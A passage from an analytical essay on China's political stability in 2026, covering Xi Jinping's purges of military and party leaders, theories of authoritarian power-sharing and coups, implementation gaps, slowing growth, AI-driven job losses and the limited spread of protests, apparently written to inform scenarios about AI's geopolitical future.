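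Investigators found that Zhang and Liu had formed "self-serving cliques", been disloyal to the party and taken huge bribes for arranging promotions, according to Xinhua's *Zhang Youxia, Liu Zhenli expelled from CPC, military* (2026). In January the army's newspaper, the *PLA Daily*, had also accused them of undermining the rule that gives the commission's chairman the final word. Its September editorial said their expulsion had removed a political danger, according to The New Indian Express' *Expulsion of top PLA generals eliminated political danger, says Chinese military mouthpiece* (2026). The party has not published evidence that would let outsiders check these charges. The charges also don't show whether the generals were motivated by greed or ambition, because selling promotions would have brought them both money and grateful subordinates.

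The losses extend well below the commission. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, estimated in February 2026 that Xi had probably purged more than 100 senior commanders since 2022. The estimate is cited in Li's *China Ousts 4 More Senior Military Commanders In Widening Purges* (2026), an article in the *Epoch Times*, a newspaper fiercely hostile to the party. In June six generals lost their seats in the national legislature, according to Zhang's *China removes 6 generals from legislature amid ongoing anti-corruption drive* (2026) in the *South China Morning Post*. Rebuilding has started but is far from finished. By August newly promoted full generals had taken over key commands, but acting or unconfirmed officers seemed to hold many other senior posts, according to CNA's *What China’s new PLA leaders reveal about Xi’s unfinished military rebuild*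 (2026).

### Beyond the army

The October 2026 plenum confirmed the expulsion of 33 officials, a record, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *China ruling party says ‘eliminated dangers’ after 33 expelled* (2026). The civilians among them included Ma Xingrui, a Politburo member who had run Xinjiang, and former heads of the industry ministry, the securities regulator and the party's diplomatic department. Only 279 of the 376 full and alternate members named in 2022 attended, 36 fewer than a year earlier, according to 黃's *中共五中全會出席率創歷史最低！33高官遭開除黨籍 「他」終於現身閉幕式* (2026), on the Taiwanese site Newtalk. Some absentees may have been ill or dead, but 35 full members, about one in six, had come under investigation or lost their seats in the legislature, according to a *South China Morning Post* count cited by Infobae.

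Discipline bodies punished 680,000 people between January and September 2026, including 105 of provincial or ministerial rank or higher. Since Xi took power in late 2012, they have punished 7.9 million people, including more than 960 senior officials, according to NPR's *Key takeaways from this week's political meeting in Beijing* (2026). That averages about 570,000 a year, and the 2026 pace is roughly 60 percent higher. For senior officials, the pace is about double the average, if both counts define "senior" in the same way. Many of these punishments are only warnings, so the totals are a better measure of the inspectors' reach than of the number of ruined careers.

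Less than a month after the plenum, the party announced an investigation of Chen Jining, Shanghai's party secretary (Xinhua, *Shanghai Party chief Chen Jining under investigation*, 2026). Of the 24 people who joined the Politburo in 2022, he is the fourth to fall. Observers had considered him a possible member of the next Standing Committee. Bill Bishop, who writes a widely read newsletter on Chinese politics, said in *Another Politburo member goes down* (2026) that he had no idea what Chen had done, and that the big rumour of the previous weeks had been about the party secretary of Chongqing.

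### What a dictator's allies can threaten

*The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), by the political scientist Milan Svolik, is useful for interpreting these events. Every dictator needs the support of generals, police chiefs and party bosses, and in return he promises them a share of power. No court can enforce that promise, since he and his allies are the highest authority in the country. Their only real protection is the threat to remove him if he takes more than his share.

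Svolik counted 303 dictators who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them in coups, or 68 percent. Popular uprisings removed 32, about 11 percent, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure for democracy. Assassins killed 20, and foreign intervention removed 16. Dictators therefore have most reason to fear insiders, but the count does not measure how likely any one dictator is to fall, because it excludes those who retired or died of natural causes.

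The threat weakens as he gathers power. Suppose an ally is deciding whether to join a plot that will succeed with probability *p*. Success would bring him a gain of *B*, and failure would cost him *C*, perhaps his life. He should join only if *pB* is greater than (1 − *p*)*C*, which means:

*p* > *C* / (*B* + *C*)

If failure would hurt a potential plotter four times as much as success would help him, he needs to be more than 80 percent sure of winning. This is much simpler than Svolik's model, but the mechanism is similar. The chance of success, *p*, falls whenever the dictator puts his own man in charge of a garrison. When one potential plotter loses confidence, it also falls for all the others. The dictator can therefore take power in steps that are each too small, or too well hidden, to justify a revolt. Eventually his allies can no longer credibly threaten him, a condition Svolik calls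 established autocracy.

A leader's allies can better resist his attempts to take more power if they can see them happening. When he breaks a clear rule, they all notice at once. Svolik gives this as one reason why ruling parties with regular meetings and fixed terms make dictatorships more stable. When China abolished presidential term limits in 2018, Xi's colleagues had such a warning, but they either would not or could not act on it.

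The evidence on very long-serving leaders fits the theory. In Kendall-Taylor and Frantz's sample, more of them fell to popular revolts than to coups, the reverse of the order in Svolik's. Coups have become rarer everywhere since the Cold War, which explains part of the difference. Still, fourteen years into his rule, Xi looks much more like an established autocrat than a contested one. In January he moved against the country's top general, which ought to be dangerous for any dictator, and nobody visibly resisted.

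### Dominance or isolation

Victor Shih's *Coalitions of the Weak* (2022) describes how a leader can protect himself from rivals. After his chosen successor Lin Biao died in 1971, Mao Zedong filled senior posts with people who could not organise against him. Some were veterans whose past could be held against them, such as those who had served under a commander who split with Mao in the 1930s. Others were young radicals with little experience and few connections. Shih argues that party elders later promoted successors with narrow networks too, which left few people able to stop Xi once he took office.

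On this reading, the purges show that Xi can remove anyone. Zhang Shengmin, the commission's one survivor, fits Shih's pattern well because he made his career in political and disciplinary work rather than commanding troops. The purged officers fit it less well, since He Weidong and Miao Hua rose to the commission under Xi, and a coalition chosen for weakness should not need purging so soon. Perhaps weak men become strong once they control troops or promotions, in which case a leader who picks them has to keep replacing them.

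Jonathan Czin and Allie Matthias of the Brookings Institution argue in *Xi's party* (2026) that by turning on his own allies, Xi has made it harder to assemble a team he trusts for the 2027 congress. Their analysis was published shortly before the October plenum. Infobae also quotes their warning that he risks greater isolation.

Government advisers and former officials told the *Wall Street Journal* that key parts of China's government had become reluctant to act, according to extracts from the newspaper's November 2026 reporting in Political Wire's *Xi Jinping Has Made His Government Afraid to Govern* (2026). Officials increasingly could not respond to economic trouble, settle important appointments or conduct basic diplomacy without explicit direction from the top. Some hid bad news from Xi and others made up good news. Former officials may have grievances, but one would expect people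 to behave this way when a mistake could end their careers.

The two readings are compatible, because Shih considers whether anyone can remove the leader, while Czin and Matthias consider whether he still has people he can rule through. Mao was both dominant and badly informed during the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to industrialise the countryside. Local officials competed to report impossible harvests, and the government announced 375 million tonnes of grain for 1958 when the true figure was about 200 million. When the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticised the campaign in a private letter in 1959, Mao dismissed him. Other officials learned not to criticise it, and the famine got much worse.

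A third possibility is that Xi is purging because he is in danger. Leaders who feel secure may also arrest generals, so the arrests are weak evidence of danger, and other observations are more informative.

| What to look at | If Xi is secure | If he is under threat | Record so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colleagues' response to a purge | Immediate pledges of loyalty | Delay or hedged wording | Shanghai's leaders pledged loyalty within a day of Chen's fall |
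| Policy | Continues as before | Concessions to other leaders | Little change at the October 2025 plenum, despite the purges |
| Vacant posts | Go to Xi's choices, or stay empty | Go to compromise candidates | Xi's military discipline chief rose, and five commission seats are empty |
| Official language | Xi remains the "core" | More talk of collective leadership | The October 2026 communique keeps the "core" |

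The first entry in the last column comes from The Straits Times' *Shanghai party pledges loyalty to Beijing as top official faces investigation* (2026), the second from Brookings' *Assessing China’s Fourth Plenum* and the last from the communique in Xinhua. All four entries suggest that Xi is secure rather than threatened. They should not be given too much weight, because pledges of loyalty are easy to make and Politburo members have even stronger reasons than ordinary citizens to hide what they think. But the case that Xi is losing control rests mostly on rumour. Washington Examiner's *Speculation swirls about Xi Jinping’s grip on power during secretive CCP meeting* reported that such speculation intensified after nine officers lost their party membership just before the October 2025 plenum, but Xi was still removing people a year later.

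Evidence that Xi is isolated would have to come from outside the table. If bad news is not reaching him, official statistics should increasingly diverge from independent measures such as electricity use or satellite images, and the government should correct failing policies late and abruptly. If he has no one he trusts, the empty seats should stay empty even after the 2027 congress, when he will be free to fill them. A full commission of experienced commanders would be evidence against Czin and Matthias's view, while one of inspectors and political officers would be consistent with both their view and Shih's.

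### Whether "factions" is still the right word

Andrew Nathan proposed the classic model of party factions in 1973. In his model, each faction was a chain of patrons and clients, and none could destroy the others. They therefore fought with some restraint, and whenever one grew too strong, the rest combined against it. The political scientist Tang Tsou objected that winners had repeatedly eliminated losers in the party's history. In the 2000s, Cheng Li described two coalitions that shared power, one built around former officials of the Communist Youth League and the other around the children of senior leaders.

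Xi's rule fits Tsou's version much better than the other two. No rival group balances him, and the leading Youth League figures lost their places at the top in 2022. The groups China specialists discuss today are mostly parts of Xi's own following. He Weidong and Miao Hua belonged to a set of officers with ties to Fujian, where Xi worked for many years. *China's purgemeister Xi Jinping strikes again* (Tatlow and Feng, 2026) explains that Chen Jining came from a network around Tsinghua University. Its leader, Chen Xi, once ran the party department in charge of senior appointments, and Xi Jinping, who took his doctorate at Tsinghua, knew him well. Chen Xi retired this summer, and Tatlow and Feng suggest that Chen Jining may then have lost his patron, or *kaoshan* (literally "a mountain to lean on").

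That explains why Chen was vulnerable, but it doesn't show that the Tsinghua group opposed Xi or had any particular aim. "Patronage network" is a more accurate term than "faction", which suggests an organised side with a programme. The party's charge of forming cliques does little to clarify which term fits, because it can describe either a conspiracy or friends who promoted one another.

Joseph Torigian's *Prestige, Manipulation, and Coercion* (2022) gives a further reason for caution about treating leadership struggles as contests between policy camps. It uses archival and other historical evidence to reconstruct the struggles after Stalin and Mao. Torigian found that Deng Xiaoping and Hua Guofeng differed much less over policy than the later official history implied. Hua, for example, had already backed large imports of foreign technology. Deng's far greater prestige from the revolution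 counted for more than whose programme more of the elite preferred.

Coercion decided the leadership struggle in Moscow in 1957. A majority of the party's top body turned against Nikita Khrushchev, which should have ended his leadership under an orderly collective system. He insisted that only the larger Central Committee could remove him, and the rules were vague enough for both sides to claim they were following them. Much therefore depended on which side could use military aircraft. The defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, used them to help bring Central Committee members to the capital, and they backed Khrushchev. Four months later Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov.

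Torigian's cases suggest that a real power struggle need not follow the split between hawks and doves in *AI 2027*. They also suggest that a scenario writer who picks the winning side still has to decide what policy follows, because the winner would owe his position to the guards, the army or his own reputation, and might adopt the loser's programme a year later.

### Orders that officials do not carry out

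Control over appointments does not guarantee control over what appointees do, as Xi himself has complained. Infobae reports that in a speech published by the party journal *Qiushi* in October 2026, he acknowledged that officials carried out some directives wrongly or not at all, and criticised people who proclaim their loyalty and then go their own way. Infobae also quotes three Asia Society analysts who caution against confusing his dominance with omnipotence, because he has to control an organisation of about 100 million members.

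Some of the problem comes from the size of the hierarchy. An order from Beijing to a township passes through the province, the city and the county, which makes four handovers. If officials faithfully carried out an illustrative 90 percent of it at each handover, about 66 percent would survive (0.9^4). Every large government faces this problem, and China's may well handle it better than most. A leader may also exaggerate the problem, because complaints about disobedient officials justify more inspections and shift the blame for bad policies.

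The October plenum called for discipline inspectors to report more regularly on local officials. Neil Thomas of the Asia Society told NPR that officials who want to avoid the inspectors' attention may take fewer risks, leading to more inertia and fewer experiments, perhaps the opposite of what Xi intended. Xi has also complained about meetings and formalities that achieve nothing, but holding a meeting is one of the safest things a frightened official can do. If Xi mistakes this caution for disloyalty and orders more inspections, officials will become even more cautious.

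Xulio Ríos, the China scholar who expects a fourth term for Xi, thinks the campaign is partly an attempt to solve this problem. He told Infobae's agency that the campaign may serve to eliminate opponents but that this isn't its only aim, and that the plenum sought to improve the leadership's ability to have its decisions carried out. If he is right, the purges should eventually make officials more obedient. But Xi was still making the same complaint after fourteen years of purges, so they work slowly, if they work at all.

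The gap is harder to see, and potentially more serious, in the armed forces. The purges have strengthened Xi's control but left key posts vacant and raised doubts about readiness for war, according to The Straits Times' *China’s purges of top military commanders spur questions about war-waging ability* (2026). Officers who owe their jobs to Xi are unlikely to disobey him openly, but they may also be less likely than Zhang Youxia was to tell him that a plan will fail.

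A writer who makes the unity assumption can therefore correctly identify who decides but still mispredict what happens next. Much foot-dragging is too minor to matter, because the leadership could stop it if it cared enough. Concealment is a more serious problem, because a leader cannot stop what he doesn't know about. A more realistic scenario would often still give China one decision-maker, but his orders would be carried out late and only in part, and some of the reports he received would be false.

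### The elite-conflict branch

Most of the time the arithmetic of plotting protects Xi, but a purge can change it. The earlier calculation assumed that an ally who stays out of the plot is safe. Suppose instead that he expects to fall anyway with probability *q*. Doing nothing then has a cost too, and the condition for joining becomes:

*p* > (1 − *q*) × *C* / (*B* + *C*)

With the same gains and losses as before, an ally who sees an even chance of prison needs only a 40 percent chance of success to act, rather than 80 percent. A purge may therefore help create the plots it is meant to prevent. The leader usually survives because the victims cannot coordinate. Each hopes to be spared, and the first to speak may be talking to an informer.

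The best trigger is an event that endangers many senior people at once and shows each of them that the others are in danger too. A failed military operation would do this, and so would a financial crisis for which Xi wanted to blame someone. A serious illness of Xi's could have the same effect if officials expected a final round of arrests before he died. Ordinary discontent is too weak, because it has probably existed for years without visible effect.

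| Variant | What happens | Effect on the two assumptions | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
| More purges | Xi removes further colleagues and nobody resists | Both hold | China, 2023 to 2026 |
| Paralysis | Officials wait for instructions and hide bad news | Unity weakens | False harvest reports, 1958 |
| Forced sharing | Colleagues make Xi give up a post or accept their candidates | Unity weakens while they bargain | Mao's partial retreat after the Great Leap |
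| Failed move | Insiders act and lose, and a larger purge follows | Unity fails for days or weeks | The attempt against Khrushchev, 1957 |
| Removal | Insiders oust Xi | Unity fails if rivals dispute the succession | Khrushchev's fall, 1964 |

The Party stays in power in every row of the table, as it did in every precedent. Paralysis is the best variant for most scenarios because it requires no conspiracy or special trigger, and there is already some evidence for it.

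Insiders are unlikely to remove the leader, but the Chinese record is too short to show how unlikely. Mao, Deng and Xi have dominated the party for roughly 55 years in total, and insiders have never ousted any of them. If an event has not happened in *n* years, a rule of thumb puts the upper limit on its annual probability at about 3/*n*, which is 5.5 percent here. The true figure is probably far lower, since few long-serving leaders fall to coups.

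Several supposed early signs of instability have turned out to be false alarms. In 2019 the gap between plenums reached nearly 600 days, the longest since Mao's time, and observers speculated about a backlash against Xi, according to CSIS's *Xi’s in Charge*. He took a third term three years later. Changes in the units that guard the leadership and the capital deserve more attention because such forces have often decided power struggles, but Beijing seldom explains the changes.

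Better signs would be setbacks or embarrassments for Xi, such as having to reinstate someone he had purged, having to share a post he now holds alone, or no longer being called the core in official documents. Open dissent counts only if it comes from someone with power to lose. Tatlow and Feng report that in November Xue Jian, a Chinese businessman in Tokyo, published a letter asking Xi to forgo a fourth term and hand over to a committee. The letter was brave, but outsiders could learn nothing about the Politburo from it, as they could if a serving member made the same request.

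## Slow growth, job losses and unrest

Purges and plots involve at most a few thousand powerful people, but instability can also start among the rest of China's 1.4 billion. Scenarios of unrest usually assume a chain of events that begins when growth slows and households suffer. The households blame the central leadership rather than an employer or a mayor. Many of them protest, and the protests spread across cities and social classes. Finally, the leadership splits over how to respond, or police and soldiers refuse to put the protests down.

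If growth has already slowed and each of the five later steps has a 50 percent chance of following from the one before, the whole chain has about a 3 percent chance of completing (0.5^5). At 80 percent per step, the chance is about 33 percent. These numbers are only illustrations, but they show why a weak economy alone is not enough to predict much about the party's survival. A crisis can also start partway along the chain, as it did in 1989.

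### Growth, property and jobs in 2026

China's economy grew 4.6 percent in the first nine months of 2026, within the official target of about 4.5 to 5 percent, as Li (2026) reports in *China's GDP expands 4.6% year-on-year*. Growth fell from 5.0 percent in the first quarter to 4.3 percent in the second, then rose to 4.5 percent in the third, according to Xinhua's *China's GDP expands 4.5 pct year on year in Q3* (2026). That growth was uneven, according to the statistics bureau's detailed figures in *国家统计局：前三季度国内生产总值1071071亿元，同比增长4.6%* (2026).

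| January to September 2026 | Change on a year earlier |
|---|---|
| Exports of goods | Up 16.4% |
| High-tech manufacturing output | Up 14.3% |
| Real disposable income per person | Up 4.4% |
| Retail sales of consumer goods | Up 1.1% |
| Consumer prices | Up 0.9% |
| Fixed investment | Down 7.2% |
| New property sales, by value | Down 13.9% |
| Investment in property development | Down 20.6% |

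China's economy depends mainly on manufacturing and exports, while households spend cautiously and construction has slumped. Some outside economists think the official growth rate is overstated. Rhodium Group, a research firm, estimated 2024 growth at 2.4 to 2.8 percent, about half the official 5 percent.

Xinhua's *China's job market remains stable, urban unemployment rate continues to fall* (2026) reported urban unemployment of 5.1 percent in October. TMTPost's *国家统计局发布2026年10月份分年龄组失业率数据* (2026) reported rates of 17.2 percent for people aged 16 to 24, 7.3 percent for those aged 25 to 29 and 3.9 percent for those aged 30 to 59.

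Youth unemployment is very high but not clearly getting worse. A bank economist quoted in *China at risk of increased youth joblessness as labour distress spreads* (2026) had expected the rate to approach 20 percent over the summer, as a record 12.7 million graduates looked for work. It reached 18.9 percent in August, which *China's Youth Unemployment Hits Record High* (Cheng, 2026) called a record and Now Finance's *9月城鎮16至24歲失業率降至18%* (2026) called the highest for a year. The record goes back less than three years, because the government changed the measure to leave out students after the old rate passed 20 percent in 2023. The August rate was the same as in August 2025, and October's was almost the same as a year earlier.

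Young graduates, construction workers, shopkeepers and families who bought flats near the top of the market face hardship. Average incomes are still rising faster than prices, however, so the hardship is not general.

### Jobs lost to AI

China has no reliable national count of jobs lost to AI, so most of the evidence is anecdotal. ABC News' *Chinese workers worry over being replaced* (2026) describes a Beijing programmer whose boss asked whether AI could soon replace human coders. Two weeks later the company laid him off with about 160 colleagues. A translator in Chengdu said pay in his trade had fallen by more than half over several years. Among industrial firms surveyed by the research company IDC, the share that said they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025, but firms can adopt these tools without dismissing workers.

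Many companies cut jobs in ways that attract little attention. In *China Inc Deploys 'Quiet' Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026), a contractor at a large internet firm told Reuters that the firm began letting contractors go in March after ordering staff to use AI agents. She said it was also hiring fewer graduates. According to Reuters, the government wants AI adoption to be fast enough to raise productivity but not so fast or so visible that job losses threaten stability.

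The government has begun to act on that worry. In October 2026 the State Council's general office issued guidelines on AI and employment with 18 tasks. Officials who review AI projects likely to cause large job losses must assess the risk to employment at the same time, though this rule covers only fields where the state controls market entry, according to the text in Yicai's *国办：拓展新兴领域人工智能就业新空间* (2026). The guidelines give priority to using AI where labour is scarce or work is dangerous and call for caution in labour-intensive industries, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026). They also encourage companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which workers get advance notice and help finding other work.

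*China Issues 18-Point Plan to Protect Workers From AI Job Losses* (Zhang and Fan, 2026) interprets the plan as a shift from dealing with layoffs after they happen to limiting them in advance. But much of the plan is only encouragement. Chinese courts had already ruled by April that a company cannot fire people simply to replace them with AI. Neither the ruling nor the buffer period does much for contractors whose contracts end or graduates who can't find work.

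The Chinese Communist Party has survived far larger job losses than any AI has caused so far. State companies laid off about 28 million workers between 1998 and 2003, roughly one in eight of the urban jobs that existed in 1998. The same share of urban jobs today would be about 60 million. Laid-off workers protested in many cities, and in 2002 tens of thousands marched in the north-eastern cities of Liaoyang and Daqing. The party jailed leaders of the Liaoyang protests, paid some of what workers were owed and stayed firmly in control. The sociologist Ching Kwan Lee, who studied these protests in her 2007 book *Against the Law*, called them "cellular" because workers mostly acted factory by factory against their own managers and local officials.

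Job losses from AI could be harder or easier for the government to manage than the state-sector layoffs of the 1990s. Rapid growth in the 1990s created private jobs for many of the laid-off state workers, while AI might take jobs without creating enough new ones. Those layoffs were also concentrated in old industrial cities, whereas AI threatens educated young people in every large city. But if AI makes the economy grow faster, the government would have more money for compensation, and mass job losses would come without the slow growth that is usually assumed to start the chain leading to unrest. China finances much of its social insurance from payroll contributions, though, so it would need another way to raise that money if wages shrank.

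### Whom people blame

People who are unhappy with the economy do not necessarily blame Beijing. Edward Cunningham, Tony Saich and Jesse Turiel of Harvard analysed interviews with more than 31,000 Chinese people between 2003 and 2016. In the last round, 93 percent were satisfied with the central government, but only 70 percent were satisfied with their township government. Caution may explain some of that gap, since complaining about a township is safer. Protesters have the same reason to target local officials. The UK government's *Country policy and information note* (2026) points out that the party does not tolerate protests that challenge its leadership.

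Martin Whyte and Scott Rozelle found a large change in how Chinese people explain poverty. Whyte's 2010 book *Myth of the Social Volcano* used a 2004 national survey to argue that most Chinese accepted large income gaps because they attributed them to talent and effort. He and Rozelle repeated the survey in 2009, 2014 and, with Michael Alisky, in 2023. In the earlier rounds, people most often blamed poverty on lack of ability, effort or education. By 2023, unequal opportunity and an unfair economic system had moved up among the leading explanations. The share who agreed that hard work is always rewarded fell from more than 60 percent to about 28 percent. About 39 percent said their family was better off than five years before, down from 77 percent in 2014.

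These results are the best available evidence linking hardship and blame, but they should be discounted somewhat. The last survey was online while the earlier ones were face to face, and it took place soon after three years of Covid restrictions. Blaming "the system" is also vaguer than blaming the party, and a person may blame the system while hoping that Xi Jinping will fix the problem.

Workers could more easily blame Beijing for job losses caused by AI than for those caused by a fall in exports, which comes from abroad. Rapid adoption of AI is national policy, and under the October guidelines officials are to press on with it. A clerk dismissed because of AI might reasonably conclude that Beijing wanted this. So far there is little sign of such anger. An analyst at the research firm Plenum told the Associated Press (via ABC News) that there seemed to be far less hostility to AI in China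 than elsewhere, and that even people worried about their jobs were often keen to start businesses with it.

### From grievance to protest

The link between economic trouble and protest is well supported. Filipe Campante, Davin Chor and Bingjing Li studied the slowdown in Chinese exports between 2013 and 2015, when export growth went from about 8 percent to a fall of nearly 3 percent. Simply comparing exports and strikes would be misleading, because strikes can themselves reduce exports. The researchers therefore predicted each prefecture's loss from what it had sold before the slowdown and how world demand for those goods later changed. In simplified form:

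predicted change in prefecture *i* = Σ *s*ᵢₖ × *g*ₖ

Here *s*ᵢₖ is product *k*'s share of the prefecture's earlier exports, and *g*ₖ is the change in trade in that product elsewhere in the world. If steel trade fell by 20 percent and phone trade grew by 10 percent, a prefecture whose exports had been 80 percent steel and 20 percent phones would have a predicted loss of 14 percent, regardless of its local politics.

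Prefectures with larger predicted export losses had significantly more strikes, according to records kept by China Labour Bulletin, a Hong Kong group. The group recorded more than 2,700 strikes and workers' protests across China in 2015, about twice as many as the year before. The hardest-hit prefectures then emphasized stability more in their annual reports and spent more on policing and welfare. The central government was more likely to replace a local party secretary if his prefecture had more strikes than its export losses would predict.

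The study therefore supports the claim that economic shocks cause protests, but weakens the claim that those protests spread. The party keeps the anger local by spending money, sending police and punishing a local official. The finding is relevant again because China now depends so heavily on exports. If they fell sharply, construction and consumer spending would be too weak to provide jobs for the people laid off.

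China Labour Bulletin closed in 2025, and the main public count of protests is now the China Dissent Monitor, which the American democracy organisation Freedom House has run since June 2022. It logged 5,343 protests and other acts of dissent in 2025, up 44 percent from 3,704 in 2024, according to Freedom House's issue for the last quarter of 2025. But it logged only 846 in the second quarter of 2026, 45 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Freedom House's *China Dissent Monitor Issue 12* (2026), and 948 in the third quarter, 33 percent fewer than a year earlier, according to Newtalk's *中國「異見」遍地開花！* (2026).

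Censorship probably explains much of this drop. In February the internet regulator told social media platforms to suppress content that "incites negative feelings". Freedom House estimates that protest posts on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, then fell by half. If censorship reduced the count of protests in the same proportion, the true number in the second quarter would have been about 10 percent higher than a year before (0.55 ÷ 0.5 = 1.1). The estimate is preliminary, and Douyin is only one of the monitor's sources, so this calculation shows only that the fall may not be real. People who collect such data also take serious risks. The citizen journalist Xiao Wu has been missing since September, reportedly detained for compiling a review of labour-rights incidents, according to Human Rights in China's *HRIC Weekly Brief* (2026).

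Even the 2025 total is low for a country of China's size, and most protests are small. The Washington Times (2022) reported that only about 7 percent of the protests Freedom House logged between June and September 2022 had 100 to 999 participants. The party has stayed in power despite much higher numbers. China's police ministry counted 87,000 public order disturbances in 2005, using a different and broader definition, and then stopped publishing the figure.

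Workers led 44 percent of the protests in the third quarter of 2026, homeowners 27 percent and rural residents 9 percent. More than half of the workers' protests were at construction sites, and most of their complaints were about unpaid wages. Homeowners' disputes with building management companies now outnumber those with developers. Freedom House also found that small businesses held more protests in the first half of 2026 than in any such period since its count began. Economic distress is reaching several classes at once, but their disputes are separate. A builder owed wages in Guangdong and a flat owner contesting a service charge in Hebei have different opponents, and each can win without the other's help.

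### Why most protests stay local

A local protest can grow quickly. Freedom House has found at least 30 cases since 2024 in which harm to one person, or in one case to animals, led hundreds of people to protest. In August 2025, residents of Jiangyou, a city in Sichuan, protested because they thought the authorities had been too lenient with teenagers who had beaten a girl. Police cracked down, and by the evening thousands were in the streets, some chanting "give us back democracy". In June 2026, the detention of animal-rights protesters in Chongqing led more residents to join, and the demonstrations lasted four days.

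In both cases, repression at first made the protest larger and turned it against the government. A harsher crackdown then ended it, and neither protest grew into a national movement. Hardship is therefore much more likely to cause a protest than a protest is to spread widely. People in other cities might sympathise, but censors remove the news, surveillance makes organisers easy to find, and a dispute over another city's school or police force doesn't affect them directly.

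Fear of repression also keeps roughly 40 percent of Chinese citizens from joining protests against the regime, according to Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick. They used list experiments, which also showed much lower support for the party than direct questions do. In such an experiment, half the respondents might see three harmless statements and agree with 1.5 of them on average, while the other half see the same three plus a sensitive one and agree with 1.9. The difference would mean that about 40 percent of people agree with the sensitive statement. Such estimates have wide margins of error. They also do not show how many of these people would protest without that fear, since many may have no strong wish to.

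### November 2022 and spring 1989

The protests against zero-Covid, the policy of stopping every outbreak with mass testing and lockdowns, are the clearest recent case of protest spreading. In October 2022 a lone protester, Peng Lifa, hung banners from a Beijing bridge criticising the policy and Xi. He later received a nine-year sentence, according to Civicus Monitor, which tracks civic freedoms. On 22 and 23 November workers at Foxconn's iPhone factory in Zhengzhou fought with guards and police over pay and Covid conditions. The next day a fire in an apartment block in Ürümqi killed ten people. Many Chinese believed that lockdown barriers had slowed the rescue, though officials denied this.

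Residents of Ürümqi marched after the fire. Vigils and protests followed in Shanghai, Beijing, Wuhan, Chengdu and other cities, and on dozens of university campuses, where students held up blank sheets of paper. Most protesters wanted an end to lockdowns, though some in Shanghai called for Xi and the party to step down. Police deployed in large numbers within days and later detained some participants. On 7 December, 13 days after the fire, the government abandoned most of its zero-COVID policy.

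Unlike wage disputes, lockdowns gave people in every city the same grievance, and everyone knew the policy came from Beijing. Xi had identified himself with it, so people could not blame their mayors instead.

How much the protests caused the change is disputed. The government had already relaxed some rules on 11 November, the Omicron variant was spreading faster than officials could trace it, and local governments were running out of money for testing. The protests most likely hastened a retreat that was coming anyway, which would explain why it was so abrupt and badly prepared. Hong Xiao and colleagues (2023) estimated about 1.9 million excess deaths in the following two months. These deaths caused no comparable unrest. They were mostly among old people and happened out of sight, and the rule that had united the protesters was gone.

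The uprising of 1989 went further along the chain.

| | Spring 1989 | November 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | Growth of about 11 percent in 1988, with inflation near 19 percent | Growth of 3 percent in 2022, with very low inflation |
| Spread | Hundreds of cities, over seven weeks | More than 20 cities, over several days |
| Organisation | Independent unions of students and workers | Almost none |
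| Leadership | Openly divided | No visible division |
| Response | Martial law, then gunfire | Arrests and an end to the policy |

China's most dangerous protests since Mao, in 1989, followed a boom. Inflation had eroded urban wages, and people resented officials who got rich by buying goods at low state prices and reselling them at market prices. A scenario writer who looked only at the growth rate would not have foreseen the protests. Consumer prices are hardly rising today, so inflation is not a current grievance.

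The split among party leaders mattered because protesters could see it. On 26 April the *People's Daily* condemned the movement as "turmoil". On 4 May Zhao Ziyang, who would later lose his post for opposing martial law, told foreign bankers that there would be no great turmoil in China. Students who heard both messages had reason to think that pressure might work, and by mid-May about a million people were on Beijing's streets. When the first troops arrived on 20 May, crowds blocked them and the army pulled back.

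Xu Qinxian, the general who commanded the 38th Group Army, refused to lead his soldiers against the demonstrators. His superiors replaced him, and his army took a leading part in the attack on the night of 3 June 1989. Stopping the attack would have taken many such refusals at once, or a leadership too divided to give the order. That happened in Leipzig on 9 October the same year, when about 70,000 East Germans marched and the security forces let them pass, a month before the Berlin Wall opened.

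The 2022 protests against zero-COVID did not test whether Chinese soldiers would still fire on protesters, as they did in 1989, because Xi dropped the policy before he needed the army. The protesters also had no senior leader to rally behind, because Xi had filled the Politburo Standing Committee with his allies a month earlier.

### Whether the party needs growth

Many scholars have argued that since Mao's death the party has justified its rule mainly by making people richer. The sociologist Dingxin Zhao calls this performance legitimacy and considers it unstable. On this view, slow growth threatens the regime itself, because people who accept the party's rule for its results may reject that rule when results are poor. An elected government, by contrast, can lose office without bringing down the system.

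The party has stayed in power while growth fell by about two-thirds, from 14.2 percent in 2007 to 4.6 percent this year. But the decline was gradual and incomes kept rising, so this is weak evidence that the party would survive a recession. By official figures, output has not fallen over a full year since 1976. Nobody knows how people who have never lived through a recession would respond to one, though the surveys by Whyte and Rozelle suggest they are more sceptical now than in 2014.

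Nationalism could replace some of the support that growth provided, though it may be a weaker substitute than outsiders suppose. After 1989 the party expanded patriotic education, and it presents itself as the force that ended a century of humiliation by foreigners. But Alastair Iain Johnston used surveys in Beijing up to 2015 to show that nationalism had not been rising and that younger residents were less nationalistic than older ones. These surveys covered one city more than a decade ago, so they are weak evidence about China today. If young people are still less nationalistic, however, appeals to nationalism may be least effective with the group that has the fewest jobs.

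Welfare helps limit unrest, though the party uses it partly for policing. The political scientist Jennifer Pan found that local governments gave a benefit meant for the poor to people they considered likely to cause trouble, and that this caused resentment among others. Xinhua reports a plan to help 25 million unemployed urban workers into new jobs between 2026 and 2030. That is a serious programme for ordinary unemployment, but it would cover fewer than half of the people who would lose their jobs if AI caused layoffs on the scale of the 1990s.

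Policing is the substitute for growth with the best record. It ended the protests in Jiangyou and Chongqing within days, and it costs much less than a welfare state. But it works best on scattered protests, and the party has generally preferred to combine it with concessions. The evidence fits a regime that can survive without fast growth but would find a sudden fall in living standards much harder to manage than a long slowdown.

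### Writing the unrest branch

Gradual layoffs are a poor trigger for unrest on their own, especially when companies make them quietly, because a grievance that builds slowly needs an event to bring people out on the same day. A scenario could have AI remove millions of office jobs over two years and then add a shock that people in many cities feel at once and blame on Beijing. The shock could be an order to automate the state banks, a failure to pay pensions, or a fatal accident involving an AI system that the government had insisted on using. It could also be a trade war that suddenly closed export markets, but the leadership could more easily blame foreigners for that.

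| Variant | What happens | Assumption that fails | Closest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|
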